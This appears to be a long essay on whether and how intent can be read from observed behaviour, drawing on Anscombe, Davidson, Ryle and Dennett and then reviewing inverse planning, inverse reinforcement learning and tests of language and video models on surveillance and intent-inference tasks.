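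She also asks whether a person can determine his own intentions just by stating them. Circumstances can discredit what he says. A stranger who arrived on the same night as the poison could not plausibly claim that he was only doing his job. But if the man making that claim has pumped water there every morning for years, an observer may have little to go on except his word.

Some motives would not show in a person's later behaviour, however long an observer watched. Anscombe calls revenge a backward-looking motive because someone who kills his brother's killer is responding to the past and need not be pursuing any further result. The evidence for revenge lies in the earlier death, which may have happened years before the camera was installed.

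### What people know about their own actions

Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. A man usually knows the position of his limbs without looking or relying on a sensation such as a tingle in the knee. Similarly, a man pumping water does not need to watch his arm to know that he is pumping.

She illustrates the difference between this knowledge and an observer's with a shopper who carries a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper picks up margarine when butter is on his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down "butter", the mistake is in the record. A surveillance system produces a record like the detective's, which can correctly list margarine without showing whether the shopper wanted it or picked up the wrong packet.

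This seems to be a good reason to ask people what they are doing, but philosophers have found problems with Anscombe's claim. Holton's *Anscombe II* points out that many people regard the sense of where one's limbs are as a form of perception, so it might be a kind of observation. Speaks's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* (2009) discusses someone who tries hard to make ten carbon copies at once. He does not know whether he has succeeded until he checks, but if he has, he made the ten copies intentionally. *Success and Knowledge in action* raises a similar problem about a person trying to swim the Channel, who cannot be sure of getting across. *Practical Knowledge* concludes that acting intentionally does not strictly require knowing one's act.

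The copier and the swimmer still know what they are trying to do, which is usually what an investigator wants to find out. Self-deception, which Speaks also considers, is a bigger problem in practice, because a person may sincerely give the wrong reason for what he did. He may also lie. Anscombe notes that "I was not aware I was doing that" is a claim, not a proof, and is sometimes hard to believe. A man seen sawing a plank will struggle to convince onlookers that he did not know he was doing it. A reliable record of an event can therefore help to test a person's explanation, even if the explanation cannot be read from the record alone.

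Anscombe argued that anyone who wants to understand a man's intentions should begin with what he does, which observers can often tell just by looking at him. She did not think that intentions were generally hidden. McGinn's *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention* gives crossing the road, reading the newspaper and buying a ticket as examples of what a casual observer can report. To learn the further intentions behind these actions, observers normally need background knowledge or have to ask. Speaks objects that how people learn about intentions does not show what intentions are, just as the blips on an instrument do not show that electrons are blips. That is a fair criticism of a theory of intention, but who should judge intent depends mainly on how people learn about it.

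### Why beliefs and desires have to be worked out together

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, explained actions by what he called a primary reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes as a belief paired with a desire or some other favourable attitude. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will turn on the lamp. If she lacked either the belief or the desire, she would have no reason to flip it.

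An observer sees only the action and has to infer both parts of the pair. If a driver turns into a side street fifty metres before a police checkpoint, at least four pairs would explain the turn.

| What the driver wanted | What he believed |
|---|---|
| To keep the police from finding drugs in his car | The police were searching cars |
| To get home in time for dinner | The queue would take twenty minutes |
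| To get home by any route | The police had closed the road |
| To buy milk | The shop in the side street was open |

If an officer knew that the driver had not noticed the checkpoint, she could rule out the first three pairs. Knowing that he wanted to avoid the police would not be enough to predict what he would do. A smuggler with that desire might turn off, but if he believes that the police chase every car that does so, he will drive straight up to the checkpoint, as a driver with no wish to avoid them might.

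Asking the driver helps, but his answer is also an action that she has to interpret. If he says he thought the road was closed, she can treat this as evidence of what he believed only if she assumes he wants to tell her the truth.

Davidson's *Mental Events* argues that decisions and actions cannot be brought under the laws of physical theory. Part of his case is that nobody can assign beliefs and desires to a person one at a time, since each makes sense only alongside many others. An interpreter has to look for a set that makes the person reasonably consistent and mostly right about obvious things. This rules out a strict law for inferring an intention from a movement, but it allows generalisations that usually hold, such as that most drivers who turn off at a particular corner live nearby.

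Observing more behaviour also narrows the possible explanations. If the driver turns there every evening, the checkpoint probably had little to do with it. If he stops, throws a package over a wall and rejoins the main road, a trip to buy milk becomes a poor explanation. He might also have remembered some rubbish he wanted to get rid of, but that story is more complicated and less likely. Davidson thought that more than one interpretation might still fit all the evidence, and he compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. His argument should therefore worry someone who has seen one turn much more than someone who has known the driver for years. Computer scientists have proved a mathematical counterpart to Davidson's claim for programs that infer goals from behaviour.

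Even if the officer knows everything the driver believed and wanted, the officer may still not know why the driver acted. The driver may have been carrying drugs and also been late for dinner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that people have many reasons for acting as they do, but only one of them is the reason they acted. Davidson argued that this is the reason that caused the action. To identify it, the officer would need to know what the driver would have done if there had been a queue but no police. The recording of that evening cannot show this, though recordings of other evenings might.

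### The twitch and the wink

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle invented an example that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous in *Thick Description* (1973). Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking as a secret signal to a friend. A third boy makes fun of the wink by imitating it badly, and he may have practised in front of a mirror. The winker might even have been pretending, to trick outsiders into thinking there was a conspiracy. A camera pointed at the eyelids would record much the same movement in every case.

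Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" a *thin* description. A *thick* description includes what the movement means, for example that a boy is practising an imitation of a friend's wink. According to Geertz, someone who winks is deliberately signalling a particular message to a particular person, in a code they both know, without others noticing.

Ryle held that winking is just contracting the eyelids on purpose where a shared code makes this a signal. He rejected the idea that a wink is a twitch plus a hidden mental event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* sets out his wider argument that if words such as "intending" named hidden episodes, onlookers could never be sure that they had used them correctly. Yet people describe each other's minds all the time, are generally right, and correct themselves when they are wrong.

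The example therefore shows that the camera's view is too narrow, not that the difference between a wink and a twitch is invisible. A wider picture might include the friend who winks back, and someone who had spent a week with the boys would probably know which of them had a twitch. Anscombe denied that an intentional action has an extra feature at the moment it happens, so a sharper picture of the eyelid would not reveal one.

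### Event words that already contain intent

Ryle's example also raises the most serious objection to separating events from intent. A wink is an event, but reporting one implies that somebody meant to do it. Reports of theft, attacks, abandoned objects and loitering also imply intent. In English law, for example, theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently.

Anscombe argued that many descriptions of what people do have the form of descriptions of intentions they have carried out. She contrasted "the stove is burning" with "the man is paying his gas bill". People can pay a bill with coins, a cheque or a telephone call, and these have no movement in common. If most events worth detecting are described this way, most alerts will give the operator a judgement of intent. Software trained on clips that people have labelled "theft" would copy their judgements of intent, even if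 its designers described it as an event detector.

In criminal law, too, an observer cannot always identify the outward act without knowing the intent, even though lawyers distinguish that act from the guilty mind. The legal philosopher Duff, in *Intention, Action and States of Mind*, gives the example of putting sugar in an aunt's tea, which can be the outward act of attempted murder only if the person believes the sugar is poison and intends to kill her.

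The usual reply is that designers can replace these words with thinner descriptions.

| Event word | A thinner description | People it no longer tells apart |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A person put an item in a bag and left the shop, and the till has no record of payment | A thief and a customer who forgot to pay |
| Attack | A person's fist struck another person's face | An assailant and a sparring partner |
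| Abandoned object | A person set down a case, left the marked area and stayed away for 60 seconds | Someone getting rid of a case and someone buying a ticket |
| Loitering | A person stayed in the marked area for 20 minutes | Someone looking for a victim and someone waiting for a friend |

The reply succeeds up to a point, because two people who disagree about the customer's honesty can still agree that she put the item in the bag. But the thinner description in the table covers more innocent people, which means more operational false positives. It also misses some thieves, such as one who swaps price labels and pays the lower price. The shop can add descriptions for swapped labels and other methods, but it needs the ordinary idea of theft to decide which ones belong on the list. Supporters of the separation ought to admit that this moves some judgement about intent from the operator to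 whoever writes the definitions.

Thin descriptions can also mislead by leaving out too much. "A hand came into contact with a face" is accurate when a man punches a woman in a pub, but an operator who read it might not hurry to send help. God and the Good Life gives the more serious example of someone describing bombing that will kill innocent people as a targeted elimination with "collateral damage".

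An operator could do little with descriptions that left out intentional action entirely. Duff can easily infer that Ian means to go to London from his buying a ticket there, but thinks he could infer nothing about Ian's intentions from a description of how Ian's body moved at the counter. A useful alert therefore has to use words such as "climbed", "struck" and "set down". These usually suggest that the person moved on purpose, although a strict definition can avoid saying so. In practice, the dividing line tends to fall between an immediate action that few people dispute and the purpose behind it. This is less tidy than a division between pure fact and pure judgement, but it still keeps an accusation of theft out of the alert.

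### Intentions that observers can see

In *The Phenomenological Mind* (2008), Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi argue that people often perceive intentions and emotions directly in what others do. A woman who watches a friend reach for a cup sees him reaching for it, without first noticing a moving arm and then inferring a hidden wish. His gaze, the shape of his hand and the coffee on the table are all part of what she sees. Infants also respond to other people's actions and expressions long before they can reason about what others believe.

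Duff defends a similar view by attacking the alternative, that people observe only "colourless movements" and have to infer the minds behind them. An observer would have to base those inferences on his own case, the only one in which he can compare behaviour with a mind. A single case would be weak evidence about everybody else, and he could never check his conclusions by looking into another mind. Listening to what people say would not help, because he would first have to infer that their sounds were speech. Duff also argues that intention and behaviour cannot be wholly separate, since nobody can coherently imagine a world in which people never did what they intended. He concludes that when he sees Ian punch Pat, he sees an intentional action and can tell a court so.

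One response is that when people see an intention, they are inferring it too quickly to notice. Someone with experience of burns may similarly see a mark on the skin as a burn without consciously reasoning about its cause. Duff replies that observers should then be able to describe the bare movements they drew the inference from, and they generally can't. This reply is not conclusive, because the brain may well use visual information that nobody could put into words. For surveillance, the dispute matters less than the error rate, and both sides can accept that observers make mistakes. Duff allows, for example, that Ian may have hit Pat by accident while demonstrating a boxer's left hook. Psychologists have run laboratory tests to measure how well people read intentions from movement.

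The argument is most convincing for an intention like reaching for the cup. The cup is in view, the intention shapes the movement as it happens, and the observer finds out within a second or two whether she was right. The argument does not show that an observer can see a plan for next week that has not yet affected the person's behaviour. As Anscombe says, an intention can be complete while remaining "a purely interior thing". Gallagher and Zahavi do not claim that every thought can be observed.

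Many security cases involve both a visible intention and a hidden one. Duff discusses Mrs Hyam, who poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and set it alight. Anyone in the street could have seen that she meant to start a fire. To find out why, Duff looks at her relations with Mrs Booth and a Mr Jones, her precautions against detection and her failure to alert the fire brigade. He also considers what she would have counted as success, and what she would have done had she found that Mrs Booth had moved away. On this reading, she aimed to frighten Mrs Booth into leaving town. Two of Mrs Booth's children died in the fire. In 1974 the House of Lords upheld Mrs Hyam's murder conviction by three votes to two. The judges disagreed about what state of mind murder required.

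Direct perception also makes it harder to argue that only people should judge intent. If an intention is visible in someone's movements, it may be visible in a recording too, and software might learn to recognise it. Gallagher and Zahavi could reply that people understand each other better by interacting than by just watching. That would support relying on the judgement of a guard who walks over and talks to the traveller, but it would give little support for relying on an operator who watches a silent clip.

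### Attributing intent in order to predict

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a strategy for predicting the behaviour of people, animals and some machines. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player can often predict a computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, without knowing how the program works. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that this strategy reliably predicts.

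In "True Believers", Daniel Dennett imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who knows all of physics but has never heard of beliefs. They overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian might reach the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle involved, and would be amazed that the human could do it so quickly.

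If successful prediction justifies attributing an intent, it matters how often such predictions have succeeded in similar cases. People have far more practice at predicting that a man with a shopping bag will go to the till than at predicting sabotage, which they rarely encounter. Competing explanations may also predict the same behaviour for a long time, as when someone leaves a suitcase in a station either as a hoax or for a friend to collect. An observer who waits ten minutes may see the friend arrive, but station staff who suspect a bomb may not be willing to wait.

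Acting on a prediction can remove the chance to test it. If guards stop everyone they expect to steal, they never learn which of those people would have paid. The guards may come to believe their judgement is excellent, because nobody they stopped left without paying.

Prediction may still be good enough for deciding where to send a guard, who can apologise if the customer was only looking for her purse, but it is less suitable for assigning blame. Dennett accepted that two sets of beliefs and desires might predict someone's behaviour equally well, with no further fact to show which was correct. A court deciding whether a defendant meant to keep the goods could not easily accept that answer.

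### How moral judgement affects judgements of intent

The arguments so far mostly assume that there is a fact about what a person intended, however hard it is to discover. Joshua Knobe (2003) found that people's judgements of intent also depend on whether they think the result was good or bad. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care at all about that harm and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. In the other story, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

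Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. His aim, foresight and indifference were the same in both stories. Philosophers call this asymmetry the *Knobe effect* or side-effect effect, and other researchers have since reproduced it many times.

The chairman's answer resembles that of the man at the pump who knew about the poison but was only doing his job. By Anscombe's test, neither man brings about the harm intentionally, because neither gives a reason for wanting it. Most people who read Knobe's story evidently used the word "intentionally" differently.

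Researchers disagree about why. Knobe came to think that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. Others think that the wish to blame the chairman distorts people's judgement, or that people say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing him. Speaks similarly discusses a professor who tells a student that the student's comment is the stupidest he has ever heard, without knowing that this is rude. He suggests that we want to call the rudeness intentional partly because we want to hold the professor responsible.

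The effect shows that two reviewers can have the same complete information about a person's state of mind and still disagree about whether he acted intentionally, because they disagree about how bad the result was. It does not show that there are no facts about intent, since everyone who read the story about harm knew that the chairman wanted profit and foresaw the damage. A review form could therefore have separate questions about what the person was trying to achieve, what he expected to happen, and how bad the result was, and avoid the word "intentional". This would probably reduce the problem but not remove it, because James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter (2010) found a similar asymmetry when they asked people whether the chairman *knew* what the programme would do to the environment.

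### How far the arguments go

These arguments establish that an observer usually needs more context the further a purpose lies from the movement. A few seconds of video may show that a man is reaching for a cup or pumping water. To find out whether he means to poison anyone, an investigator may need to know what is in the water, who told him about it, how long he has worked there and what he says when asked. The arguments do not show that it is impossible to know what another person intends. Ryle and Duff would treat that conclusion as a sign that a theory of mind had gone wrong, because it would not explain how people make such judgements successfully every day.

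The arguments also give no general reason to think that a person is better placed than a machine to judge intent. An operator with a ten-second clip has no more context than the software that selected it. A program that could read the traveller's messages and check his previous journeys might have much more, though collecting that data would intrude on many innocent people. The arguments favour a human judge mainly when that person can talk to the traveller and has time to check what he says.

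## Algorithms that infer intent: methods, limits and test results

Software can also try to work out what a person wants from what they do. Most methods reverse Dennett's strategy by starting with the actions and looking for goals that would have made them sensible.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave this idea a mathematical form and compared it with people's judgements. Their method applies Bayes' rule to goals:

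P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that a person has a certain goal, given what they have done. P(actions | goal) is the probability of those actions if the person had that goal, which the program calculates from a model of how people plan. P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before anyone saw the actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program multiplies the two terms for every goal on its list and then scales the results so they add up to 1.

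The planning model assumes that people usually take efficient routes to their goals but sometimes make detours. A single number sets how reliably they take the efficient routes.

Suppose a man enters a yard that the software divides into squares. The gate to the car park is three squares west and three north of him, and a fuel store is three squares east and three north. He moves one square at a time, and each step that shortens the route to his goal is four times as likely as each step that lengthens it. Whichever goal he has, two of the four possible steps shorten the route, so each of those has a probability of 0.4 and each of the other two has a probability of 0.1.

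He steps north, then east, then east again.

| Step | Probability if he wants to reach the store | Probability if he wants to reach the gate |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| East | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| East | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.064 | 0.004 |

The step north shortens both routes, so it does not favour either goal. Together, the three steps are 16 times as probable if he is going to the store. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the probability that he is going to the store is 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.004), or 94%.

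If only one in 100 people who cross the yard goes to the store, multiplying by the priors gives 0.01 × 0.064 = 0.00064 for the store and 0.99 × 0.004 = 0.00396 for the gate. The man has taken the same steps, but the probability that he is going to the store falls to 14%, and the gate becomes the better guess. The store is the better guess only if its prior is above one in 17, or about 6%. A manager who has no records and chooses equal priors because they seem neutral is assuming that half the people who cross the yard are going to the fuel store.

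Even a 94% probability would apply only to the man's destination. He might want to steal fuel, fill a generator or fetch his jacket. If all three errands begin with the same steps, the software's estimate of his motive can only reflect the priors somebody gave it.

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to do the calculation with standard planning software. For each goal, the software finds the shortest plan that includes the observed actions and the shortest plan that does not. The fewer extra steps the observed actions add, the better the goal explains them. In the yard, the shortest route to the store takes six steps with or without the three observed ones. The shortest route to the gate takes ten steps with them and six without. With equal priors and the same preference for short routes, this method puts the probability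 of the store at 89% instead of 94%. Both planning models rank the store first, but the exact percentage depends on which model the designer picks.

Both methods allow for inefficient behaviour. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a walker who takes an indirect path across a grid with six possible destinations. An earlier version of their method assumed perfect efficiency and would have ruled out all six. The newer version ranks three destinations highest at first, revises the ranking as the walker turns, and settles on the right one by the eleventh step.

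To see whether people reason in a similar way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They told the volunteers the dot was an alien heading for one of the goals and asked them to rate how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap. When the dot went round the wall, people gave a lower rating to a goal it could have reached sooner through the gap. They were considering what the dot would have done if it had wanted that goal.

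The best version of the model allowed the dot's goal to change, and its probabilities correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. A much simpler rule, which assumed that the dot's goal was whatever it had last moved towards, reached 0.96. When people saw the whole path and then judged what the dot's goal had been earlier, the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule. The experiments therefore support inverse planning as a description of how people judge goals in a simple maze. They do not measure how often those judgements are right, because the researchers compared the model with people's ratings and not with a true goal.

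*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to social goals, such as whether one agent is trying to help another climb a hill or to stop it. This is closer to the judgements that matter in security, because the same push could be part of either plan.

### The case for inferring goals early

In the yard, a detector that reports "a person opened the fuel store" cannot send an alert until the man has arrived. Inverse planning can raise the estimated probability that he is heading for the store when he is halfway there. Defenders of goal inference value this extra time and can point to settings where the inference works well.

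Ramírez and Geffner used a simulated computer intrusion as one of their tests. The hacker could try to gain access to servers, vandalise them, steal information or do some combination of these. There were 15 possible goals on average. Given 10% of the hacker's actions, or about two, the software ranked the true goal first in all 15 trials, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for first. With half the actions, it ranked the true goal first without ties in every trial.

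These results make sense because the possible goals were few and known, and each required particular actions. Someone who wants to copy a file has to reach the machine that holds it, and cannot easily avoid the steps in between. An early guess can also be useful even if it is uncertain. A network manager who thinks a database is the likely target can ask its users to log in again, which does little harm if the guess is wrong.

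The test conditions also favoured the method. The simulated hackers followed optimal plans, the true goal was always on the list, and the software treated all the goals as equally likely. More importantly, every goal on the list was an attack, so the software had to work out which attack was under way but never had to distinguish an attacker from an employee doing her job. Identifying the attack is what a company needs when it already has an intruder in its network. To help a company decide whether to accuse an employee, the list would also have to include ordinary work, with realistic prior probabilities for each goal.

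### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Baker's and Ramírez's methods select from a short, prewritten list of goals. A more ambitious method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, estimates a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how much the agent wants it. This could in principle reveal a goal that nobody had thought to list.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions that would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. The set is large, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because all behaviour is then equally good. Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing one reward function, such as preferring those under which the observed action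 beats the alternatives by a wide margin. An observer still cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the chosen function is the right one.

This is a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of the available kind could single out one explanation. If the man in the yard always keeps his jacket in the fuel store, a thousand recordings of him walking there will not show whether he wants the jacket or the fuel.

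Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally, but people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They explained behaviour using a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which describes how the agent acts on those wants, including its errors. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit, so the behaviour of the man in the yard is compatible with any reward function.

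| What he wants | How he chooses his steps |
|---|---|
| To reach the store | He usually takes steps that bring him closer to what he wants |
| To stay away from the store | He usually takes steps that defeat his own aim |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed habit |
| To take exactly the steps he takes | He always does what he wants |

Each combination can be made to fit everything he does, in this yard and anywhere else, so no amount of observation would rule out the absurd ones.

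Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing the simplest explanation of a man's behaviour, as a scientist normally would, is not enough to infer his goals. The observer also needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone cannot supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Once a program can reproduce the man's behaviour, a few extra instructions are enough to add "and this is all he wants" or "and he does it from habit", so these explanations are almost as simple as any can be. A realistic account has to describe both his goals and his typical mistakes, and they argue that it will probably be longer.

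This is close to Davidson's argument that an observer has to work out beliefs and desires together. The same problem arises in ordinary security work. A man who walks past an embassy four times may be a competent scout studying its entrances or a lost tourist looking for his hotel. Two analysts can read the same recording correctly and still reach different conclusions if they make different assumptions about his sense of direction.

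The theorem does not rule out inferring goals. People often predict each other well by assuming that others want roughly familiar things and pursue them with reasonable competence. But a program that reports a goal with 94% confidence relies on similar assumptions, and the 94% does not include the chance that those assumptions are wrong.

Later work showed that some assumptions make the problem much easier. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch, 2021) assumes that the observer knows how randomly the agent chooses its actions. It proves that the observer can then work out the agent's rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them, by watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments. The yard's manager could create a second environment by moving the jackets to the office. If the man keeps visiting the store,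 a jacket is much less likely to be his reason.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions cannot be told apart using various kinds of data. They also asked whether the differences between those functions matter for the intended use. Someone deciding whether to dismiss the man needs to know whether he is after his jacket or the fuel, but this isn't needed to predict his route tomorrow, because the route is the same either way.

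Intent is easier to examine in artificial agents than in people. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of an agent's "agency" and "intention", for use after an autonomous system has caused harm. The analysis includes generating counterfactual situations and comparing what the agent would do in them. An investigator can run a car's driving software through hundreds of slightly different versions of a crash, but cannot do that with a human driver.

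### Planning to mislead the observer

A person who knows that software is watching can choose actions to influence what it infers. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina (2017) distinguish hiding the real goal from pretending to have another, both of which are possible in the yard.

To hide his goal, a thief can walk three squares north before turning east. Each step north brings him equally close to the gate and the store, so with equal priors the software's estimate for the store stays at 50%. He walks no extra distance, since this is one of the shortest routes to the store. His first step east raises the probability to 80%, but by then he is only two squares away and most of the early warning has been lost.

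He can pretend to leave by going north, west and west. The software then estimates a 94% chance that he is heading for the gate. He has to turn back, so his journey takes ten steps instead of six. Four extra steps matter little to a thief who wants to fill a can, but a similar detour might take too long for someone who has to cross a guarded site in two minutes.

The designer can add "reach the store while appearing to leave" to the list of goals. A walk towards the gate then becomes slight evidence of theft, so people who really are leaving come under more suspicion. The designer also has to estimate how many thieves use the trick, but those who succeed are unlikely to appear in the records.

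It is more useful to look for actions that a deceiver cannot avoid. A fuel thief can take almost any path across a yard, but he must eventually open the tank. But unavoidable actions often come late, so an observer who waits for them loses some of the early warning that makes inference attractive.

### Attackers' preferences in security logs

Computer networks seem a promising place to infer what attackers want, because logs record their actions in detail. In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) try to infer attackers' general preferences, such as whether they care about erasing evidence. They argue that attackers change their tools constantly but keep their habits, so preferences could help identify who is behind an attack.

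Researchers analysed logs from six simulated attacks that a red team, acting as hostile hackers, carried out for the US defence research agency DARPA. Their software first links related events into networks, for example connecting a program's download of a file to its later running of that file. The largest network had 196,502 items and 469,094 connections. The software then looks for patterns that match eight types of attacker action, including gaining access, contacting an outside server, raising the attacker's privileges and deleting evidence. This reduced each attack to between 7 and 55 actions.

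Inverse reinforcement learning then assigned weights to six features of the attacker's behaviour: discoverability, attributability, sophistication, impact, evasion and duration. Because an attacker's true preferences are usually unknown, Shinde and Doshi ran two learning methods and compared the results. The rank correlations between the two sets of weights ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, but the lowest was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The weights also largely matched the features the researchers had drawn from the known storyline of each attack.

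The first half of this process is impressive event detection. It turns hundreds of thousands of log entries into a short account of what the attacker did, which an analyst can check. The second half, which infers the attacker's preferences from those actions, is harder to interpret. Two methods that receive the same list of actions and the same six features may agree because they share assumptions. The storylines don't independently confirm the preferences either, because they describe the same actions the software used to infer them.

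Some of the inferred preferences are also hard to take literally. In all six attacks, attributability was among the highest-weighted features, which would suggest that the attackers preferred actions that could identify them. But the model links this feature to contacting an outside server, which an attacker has to do to control a machine remotely. A more natural reading is that the attackers wanted control and accepted the risk of being identified.

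In another case, an attacker did not raise their privileges or erase the file they had downloaded, and the software gave negative weights to impact and evasion. Shinde and Doshi count this as a correct inference. The same log could come from an attacker who wanted impact and evasion but lacked the skill or time to achieve them. Armstrong and Mindermann described this confusion between preferences and competence.

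The weights may still work as a signature, just as a burglar's habit of entering through skylights can link several burglaries without revealing why he steals. Testing this would require several attacks by the same group, to see whether the weights stay the same when the tools change. The red team attacked as part of an exercise to evaluate security software, and the inferred preferences would not have revealed that motive.

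### Language models in a game of hidden roles

Large language models can read a description of what people did and suggest a reason in ordinary words, without needing a list of goals or an explicit model of planning. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by having models play a word game against each other.

Five of the six players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple". Nobody, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word in a sentence without lying, and then everyone votes to eliminate a player. The spy wins if they survive until two players are left or if the vote is tied three times in a row.

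The researchers tested four models from around 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Medium and Mixtral-8x22B. They compared a plain version of each with one that first guessed every player's role, and another that also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments. When playing as spies, the plain versions won 9.58% of their games on average, those that guessed roles won 13.75%, and those that also used the theorem prover won 17.08%.

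The best players' 17% win rate as the spy does not measure how often they inferred intentions correctly, because it also depends on how well the other five models detect the spy. If the players voted at random and never tied, the spy would reach the last two in a third of the games, so the models were evidently learning something from one another's descriptions.

The ranking of the three versions is uncertain. Each version played about 240 games as the spy, so the rates correspond to 23, 33 and 41 wins, and a gap of eight wins could easily be chance. The versions also faced different opponents, since only the spies without the theorem prover played against opponents that had it.

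Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their test reduces an intention to which of two words a player holds. This gives every game a correct answer, which real cases often lack, but holding a word is not the same as wanting something. The game tests whether a model can infer a hidden fact from what people choose to say. That is a useful part of reading intent, and newer models may well be much better at it, but a high score would not show that a model could tell a thief from a customer who forgot to pay.

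### Models that watch video

Video benchmarks come closer to the work of a camera operator. *IntentQA* (2026) tests models on why people in videos do what they do, and includes five sets of altered examples to catch models that rely on shortcuts in the data. *IntentVLM* (2026) combines video models with forward and inverse modelling to recognise intentions without a fixed vocabulary. Benchmarks like these can show whether a model's answer matches a human annotator's, but not whether the annotator was right, unless somebody also asked the people in the videos.

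Shomik Jain, Dan Calacci and Ashia Wilson (2024) gave videos from Amazon Ring home cameras to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and asked whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. The models almost always answered that there was no crime or that they could not tell, although 39% of the videos showed one. Yet they recommended calling the police for between 20% and 45% of the videos. Some models were less likely to do so in neighbourhoods where most residents were white, even after the researchers controlled for other factors. A householder who received only the recommendation could not tell from it whether the model had identified a crime.

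Those models are now old, but a later test found a similar tendency not to report that something was wrong. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model from 2025, on clips of one to three seconds from two collections of surveillance video. They asked it whether each clip contained anomalous human behaviour, meaning something unusual, unexpected or unsafe. They tried 13 wordings of the question, each with and without a list of the events that counted as anomalies, such as fighting and theft.

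With one wording and three-second clips from the ShanghaiTech collection, adding the list raised the model's *recall*, the share of anomalous clips that it flagged, from 4% to 53%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that were correct, fell from 100% to 81%. The F1 score, which combines the two measures and is 1 for a perfect detector, rose from 0.09 to 0.64. On the other collection, CHAD, the best F1 score was 0.48, with a recall of 34%. Longer instructions without the list did not reliably help.

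The model did much better when the researchers named the events than when it had to identify unusual events without being given a list, which supports defining events in advance. Even in its best result, it missed almost half the anomalous clips, and on an ordinary camera, where fights are rare, a smaller share of its alerts would be correct than in the test. Yao and colleagues chose clips of a few seconds because a security system has to respond quickly, so here too an earlier answer is based on less evidence.

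Event labels can also include a judgement of intent. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025), models sort short clips into 14 classes, with arson defined as "Deliberate setting of fire causing a blaze" and burglary as "Unauthorized intrusion to commit theft". There is no class for an accidental fire, so a model that correctly detects flames from a faulty heater must choose arson or another class that fits badly, such as "Explosion" or "Normal". The evaluation also includes an open-ended prompt that requests only the main actions in the clip. An operator could use the response without accepting a judgement of intent, provided that the model described the flames without saying that someone set the fire deliberately.

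Newer and larger models still make mistakes about the events themselves. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested three models released that year and their own system on 27 public recordings from British police officers' body-worn cameras, 118 minutes in all. Each system had to transcribe the speech and list events of 16 types, such as handcuffing, Taser use and roadside searches. GPT-5 then put the events into a common format, without seeing the recordings.

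| System | Event F1 (out of 100) | Reported events without adequate support in the recording | Speech with the wrong speaker or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own system | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% |

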